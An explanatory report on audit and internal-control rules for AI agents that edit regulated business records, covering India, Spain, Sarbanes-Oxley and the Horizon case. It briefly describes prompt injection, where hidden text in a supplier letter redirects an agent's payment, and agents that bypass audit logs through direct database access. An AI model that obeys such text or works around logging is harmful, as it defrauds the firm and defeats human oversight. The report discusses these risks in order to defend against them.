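# Audit Requirements for AI Actions on Regulated Business Records

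## What auditors need from a business record

Audit requirements for business records specify what a firm must record when someone changes its books or files, who must authorise the change, and how long the firm must keep the evidence. Accountants, tax authorities, drug inspectors and bank supervisors depend on these rules because they usually review changes months or years later, with little besides the records to rely on. Most of the rules predate artificial intelligence and assume that a person makes each change.

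That assumption has weakened. Accounting packages, customer databases and document systems now include AI assistants, which are built on language models and help users inside the application. Some are AI agents, which can take actions themselves, such as changing a record or sending a payment. The *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research and its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describe a sharp rise in the use of agents during 2025, with governance only starting to emerge. A firm that adopts one has to decide which changes the agent may make alone and what record of them must remain for the auditor.

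### Which records count

A compliance-sensitive record is a record that a law, regulator or auditor may require a firm to keep, produce or explain. Examples include ledgers, the batch record that documents how a drug maker produced one lot of tablets, a bank's file on a customer, and a lender's file on a refused loan.

The label can apply to a single field or a whole file. A supplier's entry in an accounting system may hold a delivery note ("use the rear gate") and a bank account number. Nobody outside the firm is likely to ask about the delivery note. The account number determines where money goes, so an auditor tracing a missing payment will want every value that field has held, at least within the retention period (the time a rule requires the firm to keep the record).

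The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's controls over financial reporting, requires those controls to keep records that reflect transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. The controls must also give reasonable assurance that money comes in and goes out only as management and directors have authorised, and that the company will prevent, or detect in time, any unauthorised use of its assets large enough to matter to the accounts. An auditor's questions about a single change to a record follow from these requirements.

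### What an auditor asks about a change

An auditor examining a change in a ledger wants to know who requested it, who prepared it and who approved it. In a small office, one person may have done all three, which is a warning sign. Under *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's manual for federal agencies, which accountants call the Green Book, managers divide the work of authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the money or goods. This is called segregation of duties, and it means that no one person may request, approve, carry out and record the same transaction.

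Auditors need correct attribution, which links each change to the person or system responsible for it. In its guidance on data integrity, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks drug makers whether their activities are "attributable to a specific individual" and whether only authorised people can change a record. A shared password breaks that link, and the same guidance has a separate entry on shared login accounts.

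The auditor then examines the change itself. An audit trail is a time-ordered log of who did what to a record, when, and what the record contained before and after. A ledger that shows only today's account number is not enough, even if the number is correct. According to *The Audit Trail and Data Integrity*, a practitioner's guide, European rules for medicine makers also call on firms to document the reason for each change or deletion and to review the trail regularly.

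Auditors next need the evidence behind the change: the invoice, the contract, the letter announcing new bank details, and some sign that the approver looked at them. Finally, a stranger should be able to reconstruct the whole sequence without relying on anyone's memory. That requires a tamper-evident log, which is built so that its owner or an auditor can detect any later alteration or deletion.

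Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor has to test a control directly and may not infer that it works from the absence of errors. If a firm made every payment correctly last year but kept no record of who approved them, its auditor has very little to test.

### Checks before and after the event

A preventive control stops an error before it takes effect, and a detective control finds it afterwards. Reconciliation, the comparison of two sets of records such as a ledger and a bank statement, is the standard detective control. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally work against fraud and improper payments and cost less for what they achieve. How well a detective control works depends on how quickly the error is corrected. This limits its use for payments, because money that has left the firm's account may never come back.

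A second approval is a preventive control in which someone explicitly agrees to one exact action before it takes effect, in addition to the original instruction. If the person who asked for the action gives it, it is a confirmation. If another authorised person gives it, and that person did not prepare the action, it is an independent approval. The two prevent different problems, even though both may be given by clicking the same button.

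### One payment, three ways

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department receives a letter from a supplier announcing a new bank account. She passes it to an AI agent in the firm's accounting software and tells the agent to update the supplier's bank details and pay the outstanding invoice for $48,200. The agent extracts the account number from the letter, overwrites the old number in the supplier's entry, matches the invoice to a purchase order and releases the payment. The clerk's single instruction has changed two compliance-sensitive records, the supplier's entry and the ledger.

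The agent may have misread a digit or picked a supplier with a similar name. A fraudster may have written the letter, or the new account may belong to the clerk. The letter may also contain text, perhaps white on a white page, that directs the agent to pay some other account, an attack known as prompt injection.

Without a second approval, the instruction goes through only automatic checks before payment. GAO lists several: validation rules that reject malformed entries, unique invoice numbers that block duplicates, and automated approval of lower-risk transactions, with a person reviewing whatever the rules flag. These would stop an account number with a missing digit, but not a valid account belonging to someone other than the supplier. The usual reconciliation may also miss the error, since the ledger shows $48,200 paid to the supplier and the bank statement shows the same amount paid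 out. The firm would probably learn of the loss when the supplier called to ask for payment.

The firm can also require the clerk's confirmation. The agent prepares both changes and holds them while the screen displays the supplier's name, the old account, the new account and the amount. The clerk can compare these with the letter and catch the misread digit. She may also catch the injected instruction, provided that the screen takes its values from the pending transaction, because a summary written by the agent could omit the crucial detail. She won't catch the forged letter, because she has already accepted it as genuine, and the step gives no protection if she is the thief. Her confirmation covers only the values on the screen, so the firm needs a new one if anything changes afterwards.

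With independent approval, the request goes to a supervisor who neither made nor prepared it, so the clerk can no longer steal alone. The supervisor can also catch the forged letter, but only by checking it against another source, for example by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already had on file. She needs to approve the change of bank details as well as the payment, because the invoice is genuine and its amount matches the purchase order, so an approver who sees only those will find nothing wrong. Once a false account is in the supplier's entry, the payment for every later invoice will go there too.

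| What goes wrong | No second approval | Clerk's confirmation | Independent approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads a digit or picks the wrong supplier | Goes through unless an automatic rule rejects it | Clerk can catch it against the letter | Supervisor can catch it against the letter |
| Outsider forges the letter | Goes through | Goes through | Supervisor can catch it by contacting the supplier on a known number |
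| Clerk substitutes her own account | Goes through | Goes through | Supervisor can catch it, unless the two collude |
| Hidden text redirects the payment | Goes through | Clerk can catch it if the screen shows the real pending values | Supervisor can catch it on the same condition |
| Evidence that remains | Instruction, letter, log of the agent's actions | The same, plus the clerk's yes to exact values at a known time | The same, plus a second name and the documents that person saw |

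The last column shows only what an approver could do. In Baltimore, several people failed to catch a forged bank change, with no AI agent involved. In December 2024 a fraudster posing as a vendor's employee submitted a false contact form through Workday, the city's software for supplier details. According to Baltimore Brew's *Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook* (2025), the city's inspector general found that one employee verified the form without confirming the name and email address, then accepted a fraudulent voided check as proof of a new account. Another employee approved a further change of account and later could not recall viewing the check. Security Affairs' *Fraudster stole over $1.5 million from city of Baltimore* reports that two employees approved the bank change after the first had verified the form, and that neither checked the documents.

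The fraud diverted $1.52 million. The city recovered $721,236 and remained $803,384 short, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*. The Baltimore Banner reported that the receiving bank noticed a mismatch between the intended payee and the account holder, so the check that worked was a detective control that the city did not operate. A city official told the paper that the employees had broken no policy. The inspector general complained that the department had no safeguards for verifying supplier information and had not corrected this after earlier frauds. The approvals took place, but nothing required the approvers to check the request against a source the fraudster did not control. Estimating how often approvers catch errors in general requires experiments.

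### Four reasons for a second yes

Firms add a second approval to catch errors, stop fraud, make someone accountable and create evidence. These purposes do not all require the same kind of approval. To catch errors, confirmation by the person who made the request may be enough, since she knows best what she meant.

Under segregation of duties, an insider needs a second person to commit fraud. GAO cautions that this control cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees may collude.

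Accountability depends on who the second person is. Under the PCAOB standard, a control is deficient in operation when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. A junior colleague who cannot refuse the request, or who does not know what a purchase order should look like, adds little accountability beyond a name in the log.

The evidence a firm should keep depends on what that person looked at. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body whose internal control framework the PCAOB uses as its example of audit criteria, distinguishes two cases in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). If an AI system matches journal entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves the posting from the AI output alone, the firm is relying on the AI and should keep the prompt, the configuration and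 the model version, with enough evidence to show that the control works. If someone repeats the match on all the items or a sample, and documents the review, the firm may need less evidence about the AI. The supervisor in the payment example faces the same choice between reading the agent's description of the letter and opening the letter.

Few rules require as much as that supervisor does. Most require that somebody with the authority to do so allowed the transaction, that the firm can show who was responsible, and that the record still exists. Under GAO's manual, managers can grant authorisation by assigning a capability to a person's login, and they "may" require several levels of approval for riskier transactions. If there are too few staff to segregate duties, managers design alternative controls, which COSO's general framework also allows. The manual does not bind private firms, and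 state and local governments and nonprofits can choose whether to adopt it. The PCAOB definition refers to authorisation by management and directors and does not mention a second approver.

Some rules do require a second person's approval. For example, US drug manufacturers must have their quality unit approve production records before they release a batch. But a firm that requires independent approval before every agent action is usually following its own judgement of the risk, and it should not tell its staff that the law requires it.

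### What an AI agent changes

Accounting departments have for years used software robots that follow fixed rules. COSO treats generative AI differently because its output is probabilistic and its models, prompts and data change often. Four differences between the two matter for records.

One concern is the speed and volume of AI actions. A clerk who mistypes an account number does it once, but an agent with a faulty setting repeats the error in every transaction until somebody notices. Volume also weakens the second approval, since nobody reads five hundred requests carefully in a morning. In an illustration about reconciliation, COSO lets the agent post an entry alone only when its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception arises. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it. Any change to the threshold needs approval from several people,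 logged evidence and a sample check afterwards. Because the human decision has moved from the single entry to the setting, it is important that the people who configure the AI do not also approve or review its output.

Errors also become harder to see, because generative AI can be "confidently wrong", as COSO puts it, and its mistakes often look valid, such as a real account that belongs to another supplier or a believable but incorrect amount. In one COSO case, an accounting team used an AI process to record expected expenses based on past invoice patterns. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the process failed to record the monthly expense. The team found the gap when it compared actual and expected figures at month-end, too late to avoid a longer close and an adjustment the following month. A second approval would not have caught the error, because the software never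 proposed an entry for anyone to review.

Documents that an agent reads may also contain instructions. A clerk treats a supplier's letter as information, but a language model receives both the letter and the clerk's request as text and may act on either. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can hijack an agent's planning in this way, and they point to research on attacks that exploit the human approver's fatigue. Whatever the agent read is therefore part of the audit evidence. The firm has to keep the letter as the agent received it, along with the items that COSO lists for AI that affects significant areas, including prompts, outputs, system messages, model version and parameters. These logs may contain sensitive data, so they also need protection.

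The remaining difference is authorship. If the agent works under the clerk's login, the audit trail shows the clerk entering an account number that she never typed. If it works under a shared departmental account, the trail shows no person at all. Bengio and colleagues say the aim is to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. They find recent work converging on agents that have their own credentials, limited in scope and time, and that act openly on behalf of a user instead of posing as that user. Separate credentials also limit the damage, since an agent that inherits its user's permissions can do whatever the user can, which was a factor in an outage at Amazon in December 2025. For the $48,200 payment, a good entry would name the clerk as requester, the agent and its model version as preparer and the supervisor as approver, and would include the old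 account number, the new one and the letter.

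## India's rule that accounting software must log every edit

The Ministry of Corporate Affairs' *Companies (Accounts) Amendment Rules, 2021* (2021), issued in March 2021, require every Indian company that keeps its books in accounting software to use only software with "a feature of recording audit trail of each and every transaction". The software must also log each change to the books with its date, and nobody may be able to disable the trail. The ministry originally set the rule to start with financial years beginning on or after 1 April 2021, but postponed it to 2022 and then to 2023, so it first applied to the year ending March 2024.

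The Ministry of Corporate Affairs also requires companies to keep their books complete, either in the format in which they first generated, sent or received them or in one that presents the information accurately. Companies must keep electronic books accessible in India at all times, as Mondaq's *Electronic Books Of Accounts In India* explains. They must also keep the audit trail unaltered for at least eight years, counted from 1 April 2023, according to KPMG's *Trends in audit trail reporting* (2025).

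Rule 11(g), a separate provision in the rules on auditors, requires the company's auditor to state each year whether the log was switched on and working throughout the year and whether anyone tampered with it. Since the second year, the auditor must also state whether the company has preserved the earlier logs. Other countries encourage audit trails for internal control or fraud prevention, and KPMG regards this public reporting duty as what sets India apart.

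The rule covers transactions, changes and dates, but it does not mention who made a change, why they made it, or whether anyone approved it beforehand. The guide to Rule 11(g) from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India lists the user's identity among the details a log may need to capture, but this is professional guidance on how to meet the rule. A company in which one clerk requests, enters and pays an invoice complies with the rule as long as the software logs each step. If the company wants a supervisor to approve the payment first, it must base that requirement on its own risk assessment or its wider internal control duties.

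### What auditors have reported

KPMG read the audit reports of the 100 largest companies on India's National Stock Exchange for the year to March 2025. It excluded four state-owned banks, whose auditors do not have to comment on the audit trail, and three companies with a different year-end and no recent annual report. Auditors reported at least one exception on the audit trail at 55 of the remaining 93 companies, or 59%.

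The two most common exceptions concerned administrators' access to the data. At 32 companies, the log did not cover changes by privileged users, meaning administrators who can alter settings or data that ordinary staff cannot. At 31, it was not running at database level. An accounting package stores its figures in a database, and an administrator with direct access to that database can change a figure without opening the package. Unless the database keeps its own log, the change will not appear in the audit trail.

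These gaps have mostly persisted. Of the 92 companies KPMG could compare across both years, 55 had exceptions in the first year and 54 in the second. Three companies cleared all their exceptions, and two others acquired new ones. KPMG attributes this mainly to dependence on software suppliers, because logging is built deep into a product and a company may have to upgrade or replace the product to fix it. That is plausible for companies of this size, which often run many systems, but it also means that the ban on software without a complete audit trail has not kept such software out of use.

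It is harder to tell how much the exceptions matter. KPMG found none based on tampering alone, and the auditors of the 55 companies identified no material weakness (a serious failing) in any company's controls over its financial statements. Other controls may explain this, such as tight limits on who holds an administrator's login. But an auditor learns very little from finding no sign of tampering where no log was kept, and KPMG warns that lapses involving privileged access can undermine the reliability of financial data.

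India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), has started to press auditors on this point. In the inspection cycle that ended in March 2026, NFRA (2026) examined ten audit firms and 42 of their audits. In all five audits it reviewed at one of the firms, Walker Chandiok & Co., the client's software had no working trail at the database level, the application level or both. NFRA picked the five largely for their risk and cautions that they do not represent the firm's work as a whole.

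At one client, "Company A", the auditor reported that the audit trail did not cover changes to master data, the standing details, such as suppliers' names and bank accounts, that many transactions use. An IT expert working for the auditor found that the trail was also switched off for sales, payments to vendors, supplier balances and production orders. The expert's report still concluded that nobody could change a transaction after posting it, and the audit partner wrote that he had found no tampering beyond the consequences of the reported exception. According to the summary in TaxGuru's *Audit Firm Walker Chandiok & Co. LLP Pulled Up by NFRA* (2026), the audit team had no evidence of other controls that made up for the missing log and had not assessed its effect. The firm defended its conclusions but accepted that it should have documented them better.

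The missing log also changed what the auditors of "Company B" needed to keep. The firm argued that auditing standards do not require it to copy every invoice it tests, since the client keeps the originals. NFRA answered that with the trail disabled, someone could alter those originals later, so the auditor should have kept copies of at least a sample in its own file. When a client's log is weak, someone else therefore has to hold evidence that the client cannot change.

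### What a log does without an approval

If the firm that paid $48,200 to a forged bank account had kept a complete log of the kind India requires, then once the supplier asked for its money, the firm could have found the day the account number changed and every payment sent to the new number since. It could have restored the old number and searched for other suppliers whose details had changed in the same week. The log might also have deterred a clerk who knew she could not erase her entry. Company A could have done little of this because its trail did not cover master data or payments to vendors.

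No log would have stopped the payment, though, because a log is a detective control and works only when somebody reads it. The Indian rule does not require firms to review the log during the year, so a false account number could stay in the supplier's entry, fully recorded, until the supplier complained. A firm can reduce this risk by using the log as a trigger. For instance, the software could hold any payment for a few days after a change of bank details and alert a manager. The hold would be a preventive control that the firm adds by choice.

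There is a reasonable case for requiring only a log. The rule applies to small companies as well as large ones, and many small companies have a single bookkeeper. If the law required a second person to approve every edit, a director would probably click through a list at the end of the week, filling the record with meaningless approvals. A log takes little effort to keep once the software has it. It records a corrected typing error and a diverted payment in the same way, and the company decides which edits to check beforehand. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes a person made each edit and an investigator can ask her why.

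### When an AI agent makes the edit

An AI agent can easily satisfy the Indian rule. If it overwrites a supplier's account number through the accounting package, the package logs the change and the date, as it would for a clerk. The entry shows the login the agent used, which may be the clerk's or a shared one. Either would meet the wording of the rule, which doesn't require a name.

The reason for the change is also missing, and the cause is the same. If a human clerk made the change, an auditor can ask her or look for the supplier's letter. If an agent made it, the explanation lies in items such as the prompt and the model version, which COSO lists as evidence but which the Indian edit log need not contain. A firm can ask the agent to write a reason in a comment field, but that text would be one more model output and could not replace the letter. Log formats proposed for AI agents have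 fields for some of these items, but a firm in India that wants them has to collect them on its own initiative.

How the agent reaches the data matters as much as its login. If developers connect it directly to the database because that is quicker to build, its edits bypass the accounting package and fall into the logging gap that KPMG found at a third of the largest companies. The agent also makes far more of these edits than an administrator doing occasional repairs.

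Indian regulators have addressed AI in audits more directly than AI in bookkeeping. Financial Express' *NFRA’s first tech guidance warns auditors of AI risks* reports that NFRA's first guidance on the subject leaves auditors responsible for their opinions however sophisticated the tool, and bars them from blaming a tool for a wrong conclusion. The guidance also calls for closer scrutiny of an agent that selects and tests audit samples than of a translation tool. It is for statutory auditors, according to TaxGuru's summary, so it does not cover how a company should label its own AI agent's edits.

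### Horizon and the wrong name in the log

The clearest example of the damage a wrong name can do is a British case that involved no AI. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office expected its subpostmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

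About 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust.

One of the Horizon bugs was named after Dalmellington, a branch in Scotland. In October 2015 the subpostmistress there recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which left her apparently £24,000 short. A log of those events would contain four dated entries under her login, all resulting from her key presses, but three would record deliveries that never happened.

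Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, edit and delete data in branch accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the original version they could insert a transaction through the branch's own counter, so the records attributed it to the branch. The Post Office had publicly denied that anyone could do this. Some of Fujitsu's support staff held a database role with wider powers than their job required, the same kind of privileged access that goes unlogged at many Indian companies. Subpostmasters could call up only limited reports, which did not let them trace the cause of a shortfall.

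English law made their position worse. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so the defendant had to find a reason to doubt it. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that might have raised doubt, such as Fujitsu's records of known errors.

The group's claim settled in the same month for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs and litigation funding. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in 2024, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own act. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its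 report in July 2025. He reported that about 1,000 people had been convicted across the United Kingdom, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened. He concluded that some employees of the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, or should have known, that the original system could produce errors.

An edit log that met the Indian wording would not have been enough to protect the subpostmasters, because the rule does not require the log to name who made each change. A log with names would have helped only if Fujitsu's staff had worked under their own. The subpostmasters needed every outside change to be recorded under a separate identity, in a log they could read themselves. A firm that lets an AI agent work under an employee's login risks the same dispute, in which the employee denies making an entry that the log attributes to her.

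### Spain's chained invoices

Fujitsu sealed its archive of branch data with checksums, numbers calculated from the data when it entered the archive. If someone had altered the data later, the checksum would no longer have matched. Fujitsu staff described these seals in witness statements for prosecutions. But a checksum can only show that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed, so four entries for one delivery would still pass the check if they were already there when the data was sealed.

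Within that limit the technique is powerful, and Spain's rules for invoicing software require a stronger form of it. The rules target software that hides sales from the tax office, for example by deleting invoices after the customer has left the shop. Royal Decree 1007/2023 requires programs to produce a record of each invoice that nobody can alter undetected, and a ministerial order of October 2024, HAC/1177/2024, sets the technical details. The government has postponed the start more than once. Under a royal decree-law of December 2025, the duty begins on 1 January 2027 for companies that pay corporation tax and on 1 July 2027 for most other businesses, including the self-employed. Firms that already send their invoice data to the tax agency almost immediately under an older scheme are exempt.

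The method uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and a small change gives a different one. In the Spanish scheme, the program calculates each invoice record's hash from the seller's tax number, the invoice's number, date and type, the tax, the total, the time of creation and the hash of the previous record. Each hash therefore depends on all the earlier ones, and the records form a chain.

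A toy version shows the effect. Each invoice's fingerprint is the remainder after adding 7 times the previous fingerprint, the invoice's number and its amount in euros, then dividing by 997. The first invoice uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. Invoice 1, for €1,200, gives 0 + 1 + 1,200 = 1,201, and the remainder is 204. Invoice 2, for €850, gives 7 × 204 + 2 + 850 = 2,280, and the remainder is 286. Invoice 3, for €430, gives 7 × 286 + 3 + 430 = 2,435, and the remainder is 441.

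Now the shop's owner cuts invoice 2 from €850 to €350 to hide €500 of sales.

| Invoice | Original amount | Fingerprint at issue | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,200 | 204 | 204 |
| 2 | €850 (now €350) | 286 | 783 |
| 3 | €430 | 441 | 929 |

An inspector who recalculates the chain finds that invoice 2 should have the fingerprint 783, but the file contains 286. If the owner replaces 286 with 783, invoice 3 no longer matches, because its stored fingerprint of 441 fits only 286. Deleting invoice 2 also breaks the chain, because invoice 3 would then follow 204, which gives 864 instead of 441. A change to any record breaks the chain at that record or at the next one.

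The toy example lets a forger change an amount without changing the fingerprint, a flaw that real systems avoid. Raising invoice 2 by €997, to €1,847, would still give 286. Spain specifies SHA-256, a standard function with 2²⁵⁶ possible results, designed to make it infeasible to find other data that matches a given fingerprint.

The owner could also change invoice 2 and recalculate the chain from that point, storing 204, 783 and 929. The new chain would be consistent, so an inspector could not detect the change from the file alone. The owner could instead delete invoice 3, the last in the chain, leaving 204 and 286 with no break between them. Only a copy of the original 441 kept outside the owner's control would expose either change.

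This is why the Spanish rules require more than the chain. A business can use a program that sends each record to the tax agency as it issues the invoice, a mode known as Verifactu, so the agency has its own copy. Otherwise the program must sign every record electronically and log system events. Invoices also have a QR code that customers can use to check the invoice against the agency's data or report it. To correct a mistake, the business adds a new record that cancels or amends the old one, and both stay in the chain. As in India, nobody has to approve an invoice beforehand, and a sale that the shop never enters leaves no record to check.

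A firm could protect its AI agent's log in the same way if the agent cannot write the fingerprints and the firm regularly copies the latest one to a place that neither the agent nor its administrators can reach. The chain could not correct an entry logged under the wrong name, but it could help with the most common gap in India, the lack of a log for changes made directly in the database. If an administrator or agent altered a ledger entry this way, the entry would no longer match its fingerprint. The next check would reveal which entry had changed, but not who changed it or what it contained before.

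## Journal entries under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

India and Spain regulate accounting software, while the United States, at least for listed companies, relies more on the people who vouch for the accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had moved $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs into asset accounts, which made losses look like profits. Its accountants did this with journal entries, the dated records that post an amount to one account and a matching amount to another. An edit log like India's would have recorded those entries but not stopped them, because the finance chief had ordered them.

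### What the Act requires

The Act covers companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief must certify in every quarterly and annual report that, as far as they know, it contains no materially untrue statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls, and they must tell the auditors about significant weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Section 906 requires a second certificate. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not comply faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the false certification is wilful.

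The chief executive and chief financial officer, who certify the accounts, will not have seen most of the entries behind them. Large companies often ask lower-level managers to sign for their own areas, although the Act does not prescribe this. An AI agent cannot sign, so one of those managers must take responsibility for its entries.

Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works, and to publish its conclusion. SEC rules require management to use a recognised control framework and keep evidence that reasonably supports the assessment. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, following the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. Section 404(c) exempts smaller companies from the auditor requirement, as the Federal Register's *Amendments to the Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer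 Definitions* (2019) explains. The auditor's opinion is currently required for most established companies whose publicly traded shares are worth at least $700 million, and for many above $75 million.

Section 802 made it a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or the work of a federal agency. It applies to anyone and covers acts in contemplation of a federal matter, so a person can commit the crime before an investigation opens. Because the offence requires knowledge and intent, a user does not commit this crime when an agent makes an accidental error in an entry. A finance manager who tells an agent to backdate an entry to mislead the SEC may well commit it, and the stored prompt would be evidence of the manager's intent.

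The Act does not require a second person to approve a journal entry, but companies add this step because a documented review is a straightforward way to show that their controls work.

### Changes in 2026

The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, proposed in May 2026, would sort companies into two main groups and require the auditor's opinion on controls only from the larger ones. According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, a company would join the larger group only after 60 months of reporting and with at least $2 billion of publicly traded shares, measured in two consecutive years. The SEC estimates that 81% of reporting companies would fall outside that group, although they account for only about 6.5% of the market by value of traded shares. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, estimates that about 1,600 companies would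 no longer need the auditor's opinion.

In comments to the SEC, investors and companies disagreed about the $2 billion threshold and the wider exemption. The rule is not final. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a review from late November, the law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027 and doubts that all of the SEC's reforms will outlast the current administration.

Management would still have to assess its controls, and officers would still certify the accounts. *SOX 404(b) Changes*, by the accounting firm Frazier & Deeter, suggests that management could find it harder to show that its controls work, since it would have no outside opinion to rely on. A separate SEC proposal would let companies replace three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's Three-Part Proposal In Support Of Capital Formation* (2026). A company that did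 so would presumably need its officers' certificates only twice a year, and an error in a September accrual could go longer without outside attention.

The PCAOB's changes mostly concern audit firms. QC 1000, its standard on firms' quality control systems, takes effect on 15 December 2026. In September the PCAOB shortened the time firms must keep records of those systems from seven years to five, and the SEC approved the amendments in November, as Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The seven-year rule for an auditor's working papers on each client is separate. The board also plans to focus its inspections less on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems.

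None of this creates special rules for entries that an AI agent prepares, and for now auditors apply their existing standards. In April, when the PCAOB asked for comment on its priorities, board member George Botic invited suggestions for updating audit standards as companies and auditors use more AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

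### A $1.2 million accrual

An accrual records a cost in the period when a company received the goods or service, even if the invoice arrives later. Suppose a listed manufacturer hires an engineering contractor at $150 an hour. By the end of September, the contractor's timesheets show 10,000 hours for the quarter. The contractor has billed 2,000 of them, and the manufacturer recorded that invoice in August. The remaining 8,000 hours cost $1.2 million, so without an accrual the quarter's profit would be too high by that amount.

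An AI agent in the accounting software reads the timesheets and the contract, subtracts the August invoice and drafts the entry. It adds $1.2 million to engineering costs and $1.2 million to accrued liabilities, the account for money owed but not yet billed. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), a catalogue of business agents, includes one that calculates accruals from business rules, past patterns and cutoff dates. Another drafts journal entries and is advertised as offering 70% faster "zero-touch" processing. The manufacturer in this example wants a person to review the entry before it takes effect.

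**Access rights.** The agent's own login lets it read the contract, the timesheets and the supplier's invoices, and save a draft entry. It cannot post an entry, change a posted one, delete anything or alter its own settings. The administrator who configures the agent cannot approve its drafts. An auditor will check who held each of these rights throughout the quarter, because an administrator who gave herself approval rights for one evening could have posted any entry during that time.

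An accounting manager reviews the draft entry. She multiplies the hours by the contract rate and searches the supplier's account for invoices the company has already recorded. If the agent had missed the August invoice, the draft would have been $1.5 million, counting $300,000 twice. She also asks the project engineer whether the contractor worked until the end of September, since the contractor wrote the timesheets itself.

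Once the reviewer approves the entry, the ledger software checks that she did not prepare it and that the amounts match the ones she saw. It then posts the entry and locks it, so any correction requires a new entry. On 1 October the software reverses the accrual so that the work is not counted again when the invoice arrives. The company can then compare the invoice with its estimate. A bill for $1.26 million would mean the accrual was $60,000 too low.

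The auditor starts with a list of all entries for the period and checks that it is complete, for example by adding the entries to the opening balances and comparing the result with the closing balances, which would not match if an entry were missing. The PCAOB's standard on fraud, *AS 2401*, then requires the auditor to test journal entries, paying particular attention to the end of the period. Its warning signs include round amounts, little or no explanation, and entries by people who do not usually make them. This accrual was recorded late in the period and for a round amount, so the auditor may well select it.

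An unusual preparer is a much less useful warning sign if one agent drafts nearly every entry, so the auditor also needs to know who asked the agent for the entry. She also needs to look beyond the list of entries for accruals the agent never drafted, like the missing one in COSO's case of the supplier that changed its billing pattern. Auditors usually look for such omissions by reading invoices and payments from the weeks after the quarter closed and checking which period the work belonged to.

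### Why a click is weak evidence of review

*AS 2201* ranks the ways an auditor can test a control by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough alone. In a 2013 alert, PCAOB staff told auditors that a sign-off on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective.

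Pressing an approval button records a digital sign-off. The record reliably shows that someone used the manager's login at a certain time, but a busy manager can press the button without opening a document. In the later case of Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders, approvers missed an error in this way. The company can keep better evidence by adding records that each show something more about the approval.

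| What the company kept | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Login and time of approval | Someone using that login approved the entry | Whether she looked at anything |
| The exact values and documents on her screen | Which version she approved and what she could have read | Whether she read it |
| Her recalculation, the August invoice number and the engineer's reply | She checked the hours, the rate and the earlier bill | Whether she would notice other errors |
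| A $1.5 million draft that she sent back, with her reason | Her review stopped a real error | How many errors she missed |

Approval times can also be evidence against the control. If the log shows forty approvals in three minutes, the auditor has good reason to think that no one reviewed the entries. A rejected draft is valuable evidence of review, but many systems overwrite it when the agent produces a corrected one.

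The manager reviewing an agent's journal entry should choose the supporting documents herself, or at least look beyond the ones the agent cites. *FinBalance* (2026) tested language models on drafting entries from sets of synthetic business documents. In one part of the test, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Explicitly telling the models to cite carefully lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points. An auditor who followed such a citation would find documents that don't support a correct figure, and a reviewer who relied on those documents might approve an incorrect one.

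A company can partly negotiate how much of this evidence it needs. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises management to agree early with its auditors on what will count as sufficient. That is sensible, because nobody can reconstruct months later what a reviewer looked at.

### Why a model update matters to the auditor

Suppose the manufacturer relies on the agent, instead of the manager, to search for earlier invoices. The agent's search is then an automated control. An auditor can test an automated control in conventional software on very few items because the software does the same thing every time. *AS 2201* also allows her to use the result in later years without repeating the test, if she verifies that the program has not changed and that the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work.

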